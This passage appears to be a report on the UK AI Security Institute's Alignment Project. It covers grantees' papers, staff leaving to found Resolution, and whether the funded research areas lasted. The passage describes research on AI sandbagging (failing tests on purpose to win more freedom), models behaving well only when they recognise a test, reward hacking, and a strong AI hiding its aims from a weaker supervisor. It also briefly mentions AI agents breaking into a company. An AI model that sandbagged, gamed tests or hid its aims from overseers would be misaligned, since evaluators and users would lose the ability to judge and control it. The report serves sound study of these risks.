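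Ganguli was not new to alignment funding, since Open Philanthropy had listed him among its five interpretability grantees. But the project gave Silverstein a reason to apply her method to alignment, so it more clearly brought in a new question than new people.

### Two economists and a spending cap

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are the best evidence that the call reached people outside AI safety. They specialise in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that people who know more than the organiser still do what the organiser wants. In its agenda, AISI had cited a paper they wrote in 2005 and asked whether the paper's ideas could help with AI systems that have abilities nobody foresaw.

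Their first paper from the grant is a draft dated 2 September 2026, with a third author, Andrew Koh, who works at Columbia and Google DeepMind. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an AI agent whose user knows neither its goals nor its abilities. The main assumption is that the agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but cannot fake an ability it lacks.

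In a simplified version of their sandbagging example, a company lets an AI agent place orders. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything up to £1,000, but without a cap the agent would always spend more than the right amount. The company can only set a spending cap, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The best cap is £900 if the agent would otherwise overspend by £100, and £700 if it would overspend by £300.

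Now suppose there are strong agents and weak agents, and the company gives each one a difficult test before deciding on its cap.

- **Strong agents are better aligned.** They want to overspend by £100 and weak agents by £300. The company offers £900 to those that pass and £700 to those that fail. A strong agent passes because it wants the higher cap, and a weak one can't. Each agent gets exactly the cap that the company would have chosen if it had known everything.
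- **Strong agents are worse aligned.** The company would like to give them £700 and give weak agents £900. But a strong agent can fail the test deliberately and collect the higher cap. The test is now useless, and the company has to set one cap for everyone, at about £780 if the two kinds are equally common.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in a more general mathematical model. AI companies already use tests before release to decide how much freedom to give an AI model. If a model can sandbag, the proof suggests that these tests work well when ability and alignment improve together, and fail when the most capable models are also the least aligned. Nobody knows which case describes future AI, so the result is more useful as a reason for caution about relying on tests than as a guide to improving them.

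The paper also compares two ways to improve training. One makes the AI's aims closer to the user's on average. The other, which the paper calls interpretability, makes the user more certain what those aims are. Progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable, so a funder that accepted this would be unwise to spend everything on one.

The most hopeful result concerns a weak AI that supervises a strong one. The weak AI may be biased too, but it can see the strong AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The designer lets the weak AI choose the strong one's reward scheme from a menu. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu from which the weak AI will always prefer a scheme that makes the strong AI do what the human wants, whatever bias either AI has. This would be remarkable if it worked in practice, but it fails if the strong AI can hide its aims from the weak one, which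 is one of alignment researchers' main worries.

The economists call their examples "certainly oversimplified". They also treat an AI as if it had stable preferences, arguing that companies will want AI systems to behave coherently. A model that behaves differently when someone rephrases the request would not fit the theory well.

AISI's description of the award in February mentioned how an AI adapts to a user's preferences over time and how to decide what it should remember or forget. The September paper concentrates on neither, and its last example is about scalable oversight, AISI's own speciality. The economists thank Jacob Pfau, a co-author of AISI's debate safety case, for helpful conversations. AISI may have influenced their choice of examples, but two economists who had just started to read about alignment would have come across scalable oversight anyway.

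The draft, an economics paper on alignment, attracted attention quickly. Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, an economics commentary, says that the draft went viral on social media, and relates it to OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cited it the same month. That citation is in a list of related work and does not show that anyone has used the method, but the draft had found readers in both economics and alignment.

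### Other results so far

The German award went to researchers who were already studying models' awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Sahar Abdelnabi was among the first to report this awareness in openly downloadable models, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned because the model so often said that it was being tested. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), where Abdelnabi leads a research group, says the project will develop ways to counteract this awareness and make tests more reliable. Others had already reduced it by altering a model's internal activity, so the grant continues existing work on a problem that had become more urgent.

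The reward hacking paper uses a similar method. The researchers recorded an AI model's internal activity as it wrote software and found a direction in that activity associated with cheating to get a better score. They then pushed the activity the other way. They acknowledge that they tested only one model, mainly on one set of coding tasks, and had few examples of cheating to learn from because these are expensive to collect. They also note that another AI model judged which attempts counted as cheating, although they checked its judgements against people's. The results therefore justify trying the method on more models, but are not yet enough for a developer to depend on it.

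The midtraining paper tests an idea from the AI companies. Midtraining comes between a model's pretraining on general text and its post-training, and a developer can use it to teach the model about good behaviour. The paper cites work that OpenAI published in March 2026 and Anthropic in May, after AISI had announced the grants. The team must have adapted its plans at least a little as the companies published, which is one advantage of funding researchers who already follow the subject closely. The paper is an early example of the outside research that OpenAI said it wanted to fund.

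The two papers on complexity theory, *How to Avoid Debate* and the rewinding paper, are closest to AISI's own interests. The rewinding paper is named after a standard cryptographic technique in which one returns a program to an earlier state and asks it a different question. The paper's team proved results about its protocol, built and tested it, and used AI to write much of the code.

Four of the five papers that credit the Alignment Project also credit other funders. The fifth, by economists, credits only the Alignment Project. America's National Science Foundation supported the rewinding paper, and ARIA, a partner in the Alignment Project, funded one of its authors, the cryptographer Ron Rothblum. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helped fund the midtraining paper. On the other two papers, individual authors held fellowships. Some of this research might have happened without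 AISI, perhaps more slowly or on a smaller scale.

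## Did the alignment areas last beyond the first round?

When DSIT announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised a second call, which would have shown which of the eleven alignment areas AISI thought worth keeping. In March, AISI still expected applications to reopen that summer, but by August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. In the meantime, some of the people who had run the Alignment Project had left to start their own research organisation, with several times as much money.

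### The round that did not open

AISI did not rule out a later call. In August it still expected to run other academic grant programmes, and it said the Alignment Project's funders might consider grants above £1 million in future. In March it was also planning to write more about the research areas it had covered only briefly, so that they would be as detailed as the others.

AISI may now have the money for another funding call. The extra £120 million the government promised in October is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes it as support for AISI's testing and research, which could include grants. But neither Eastern Eye nor The Straits Times mentions grants for alignment, and both link the wider package mainly to cyberattacks and biological threats.

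### The departures from AISI

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in May that he was leaving. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research, but would continue to advise AISI. In June he launched the non-profit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a small organisation that studies how AI models learn. More of AISI's alignment researchers were due to join.

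None of the public accounts by AISI, Irving or Resolution links these departures to the missing round. AISI gave no reason for its change of plan, and Irving's farewell post does not discuss the grants. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because AISI went through other upheavals in the same months. The government dissolved DSIT in July, and by late August the interim director, Adam Beaumont, had left to return to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

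### Who supports the grantees now?

Alignment Project grants can last two years, so some may run into 2028. AISI appears to remain responsible for them, since Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported in February that AISI would oversee the programme through its existing process.

It is less clear who gives the grantees scientific advice. In August AISI was still offering them its alignment team's help throughout their projects, but it may have written the offer before the departures. It does not seem to have announced who took over from any research sponsors who left. An experienced AI researcher could probably manage without a sponsor, but an economist who relied on a monthly call to learn what others had already tried would lose much more.

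AISI still has some people working on alignment. Its home page lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on, and two of the eight vacancies in its *Current openings* on 12 October 2026 have "alignment" in their title or heading. One is in an "Alignment Red Team". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, so this team probably looks for misaligned behaviour in existing models.

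The other vacancy, the only one under the heading "Alignment", is for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. In an earlier advertisement for the same team, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it wanted to know how people could lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems, and that practical remedies needed more study, "especially beyond traditional alignment and control work". This work is quite different from the theory of debate. But vacancies show only whom AISI wants to hire, and some theorists may have stayed.

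In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 29 June, Irving described AISI's future work as testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting against misuse and loss of control, and advising governments. He did not mention alignment theory, but he was answering a broad question and may not have meant to give a complete list.

### Why Resolution wants more theory

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave the new organisation $160 million (about £120 million) in July. Resolution describes $108 million of this as the base grant, which alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The remaining $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its awards more than five months after its application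 deadline.

Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley, California. Its founders think AI companies rely too heavily on methods that have worked so far, without understanding when they will fail. Irving told Reed that the companies all plan some mix of training models to have a good character, using AI to supervise AI, and monitoring the results. He thinks this could work, but the companies have tested it only on models that are still less capable than people in important respects.

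Irving's example is Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may carry good behaviour into new situations more reliably, and one story about an old model can't show how often the problem occurs. But it explains why he wants a reason to expect good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as well as a record of it in familiar ones.

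One kind of reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if the developer uses enough training time, data and other resources. Such proofs exist for some simple learning methods but not for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks. It plans instead to assume that training has certain properties, prove guarantees from those assumptions, and then make real training match them as closely as possible.

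The gap between the two could still be large. A theorem might correctly show that honesty is the best strategy for both sides in a debate. But training usually improves a model in small steps, so it might stop at a strategy that no small change improves, such as giving vague answers that are hard to attack. Resolution therefore calls for specialists in learning theory to work out which strategies training can reach, alongside the people who design the debates.

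Resolution also hopes that AI systems can do much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer because it provides two checks on an AI's idea: whether the proof has a gap and whether experiments contradict the idea. AISI had earlier invited work on automating alignment research, but warned that automation might succeed on some problems and fail on others. Resolution's founders have similar doubts, because research also requires judging which theorems and experiments are worth attempting, and an AI's mistakes in those judgements may be very hard to catch.

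### Resolution's portfolio and AISI's list

Resolution has named five areas of interest and expects to begin with some of them. The table compares the five with the Alignment Project's eleven.

| Alignment Project area | Closest part of Resolution's portfolio |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | None |
| Complexity theory | Scalable oversight, including debate |
| Economic theory and game theory | Game theory, including mechanism design |
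| Probabilistic methods | Heuristic arguments, including estimates of rare failures; Scientist AI comes under scalable oversight |
| Learning theory | Learning theory |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly: experiments on scalable oversight |
| Cognitive science | None |
| Interpretability | Partly: heuristic arguments and personas |
| Benchmark design | None |
| Post-training | Partly: personas and scalable oversight |
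| AI control | None |

Heuristic arguments are explanations of a model's behaviour that fall short of a full proof but may still allow useful predictions, such as of rare dangerous answers. Research on personas looks for a few underlying traits that explain much of a model's behaviour. If flattery and dishonesty rose and fell together during training, for example, a developer might be able to reduce both at once.

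Four of AISI's five most theoretical areas have a clear counterpart at Resolution, all except information theory and cryptography. Most of the practical areas have only a partial counterpart or none. AI control is absent, which fits the founders' worry that urgent work on present systems could draw them away from longer-term problems. Resolution's portfolio also includes subjects that AISI did not list as separate areas, such as agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. Resolution may still add or drop areas, depending on which research directors it hires.

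The two lists also have different structures. AISI's academic headings split the questions about debate among seven areas, whereas Resolution puts debate under scalable oversight, where complexity theorists and people who run experiments would work together. This suggests AISI's headings were more useful for inviting people into alignment research than for organising their work.

### A wider following, or the same researchers?

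The continuity in scalable oversight is weak evidence that others had taken up AISI's area, because researchers usually keep their interests when they change jobs. Irving helped invent debate in 2018, Pfau co-wrote AISI's safety argument based on it, and both now work at Resolution.

Learning theory is a better case, because half of it came from elsewhere. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which studies models where many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Its researchers hope to learn when during training a developer can most easily change what a model will do. That would not tell the developer which behaviour to reward, but the founders expect scalable oversight to help with this. One reason they give for the merger is their experience of working together while some of them were still at AISI. AISI can take some credit for that as an employer and research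 partner, but the founders do not attribute the merger to the Alignment Project's call.

Coefficient Giving's funding decision is the strongest evidence of outside support. Its 2021 call had no heading for complexity theory, game theory or learning theory. Five years later, it committed far more money to an organisation built around these fields than it had given to all the researchers funded through that call.

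AISI's list may have had little to do with this change. Resolution's main argument for acting now is that AI systems have become good enough at mathematics to speed up theoretical work, which would be just as persuasive without the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also backed one group with well-known leaders, and it could admire that group without believing that economists or complexity theorists in general should work on alignment.

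Jack Clark of Anthropic also welcomed the new organisation. In issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he described its research areas and argued that it could warn the public if leading companies did something dangerous. Anthropic is one of the Alignment Project's partners, so Clark already had a connection with the subject, and most of his description of the research came from Resolution's own announcement.

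Resolution is less useful as a replacement for the missing second round. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in eight countries, while Resolution will mainly employ its own researchers. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need much supervision, and its founders admit that it may leave fewer experienced researchers for other organisations. A young economist whose first alignment job came from a grant would probably find it hard to get a job there when the grant ended.

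The Coefficient Giving grant includes a small budget for researchers elsewhere. Resolution plans to share its results openly by default, after checking whether they could be misused. It may also give more grants later. These plans could help former grantees, but only if their work interests Resolution's directors. The Alignment Project, by contrast, was open to anyone with a good idea about alignment, even in a subject that AISI had not listed.

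### Reviews and other funders

The 2025 *Shallow Review*, a survey of technical AI safety research, shows that others recognised at least part of AISI's agenda. Its *Theory* section has a category called "Asymptotic guarantees", for proofs that a safety method will work given enough resources. The description lists complexity theory, game theory and learning theory as useful tools, which is close to the approach AISI's theorists took.

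The category has only four of the 65 papers listed across the section's nine categories, and AISI's staff may well have written some of those four. The review covers the year before the first awards, so the grants cannot explain why the category exists. The category is better evidence that AISI's theorists already had a recognisable approach than that their call created one.

Other AISI areas appear in the review under different names or with different meanings. "Heuristic explanations", with five papers, includes the estimates of rare failures that AISI put under probabilistic methods. "The Learning-Theoretic Agenda", with six, aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both people and AI, while AISI's learning theory area was mostly about what a model learns from its training data. Someone who searched for "learning theory" in alignment would find both, along with Timaeus's version,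 and might wrongly assume that they were branches of one subject.

The Alignment Project's partners have not obviously adopted its headings for their own funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams in its Safeguarded AI programme as experts in category theory (a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the relations between them), formal verification (proving that a program meets an exact specification) and sociotechnical integration. ARIA was already running this programme when the Alignment Project began, so it had little reason to rename the work. By October 2026 ARIA was also accepting applications for Scaling Trust, another programme under ARIA's own heading.

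Of the alignment areas, AI control has been put into practice the most. According to Irving, no AI company had control protections when AISI began researching them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their models have done. Other groups were also working on control, so it is uncertain how much AISI did to persuade the companies. The Alignment Project deserves even less credit, because control already had a name and specialists before the call opened.

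### The four tests, area by area

Six of the areas are named after older disciplines, such as economics, so the names would be in use without AISI. A useful test of whether these areas lasted is whether people outside the scheme treat each discipline as a distinct part of alignment research.

AISI's use of the headings barely distinguishes the areas. It kept all eleven on the Alignment Project's website after the first round, but it has not had to choose between them in another call. It names only alignment and control on its main home page. The table therefore covers the other three tests, using the awards and papers already described.

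| Area | Do outsiders use the heading for alignment work? | Did known awards bring in new people or questions? | Have others organised work around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | No clear sign | No known award | No clear sign |
| Complexity theory | As a tool for asymptotic guarantees | Partly: new results on existing methods | Resolution, within scalable oversight |
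| Economic theory and game theory | Game theory, as a tool for asymptotic guarantees | Yes: economists applied mechanism design to AI | Resolution, as game theory |
| Probabilistic methods | Mostly under other names | No: Scientist AI came first | Resolution, within heuristic arguments |
| Learning theory | Yes, but with several meanings | Yes: a physicist applied her method to alignment | Resolution |
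| Reinforcement learning | No clear sign as a separate area | No known award | No clear sign |
| Cognitive science | No clear sign | No known award | No clear sign |
| Interpretability | Yes, before the call | Little: mostly existing methods | Yes, since at least 2021 |
| Benchmark design | Yes, as a general term | Little: the team already studied the problem | Partly, before the call |
| Post-training | Yes, as a general term | Partly: a test of recent company methods | Partly, before the call |
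| AI control | Yes, before the call | No known award | Yes, before the call |

Interpretability and AI control are the areas most used outside AISI, but AISI adopted both from other people. Economic theory has the best evidence of a change that followed the call. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris wrote a kind of paper that was new for them, people in economics and alignment noticed it, and Resolution's plans now include mechanism design. The paper is unlikely to have caused those plans, because Resolution announced them in June, almost three months before the date on the draft.

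Work on complexity theory has continued, with new results from grantees, but its largest institutional supporter is an organisation that AISI's former chief scientist helped to found. An independent university group or a second funder with its own call would be better evidence of a lasting research area. Learning theory has more independent support because Timaeus was already working on it, though researchers have yet to agree on what the name covers.

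The results for information theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science are the least certain, because most of the 60 awards are unidentified and AISI may have funded several good projects in each area. Cognitive science also moves more slowly than research done entirely on computers. A psychologist who won a grant in February 2026 may need a year or more to recruit participants, run an experiment on how they judge AI answers, and publish the results.
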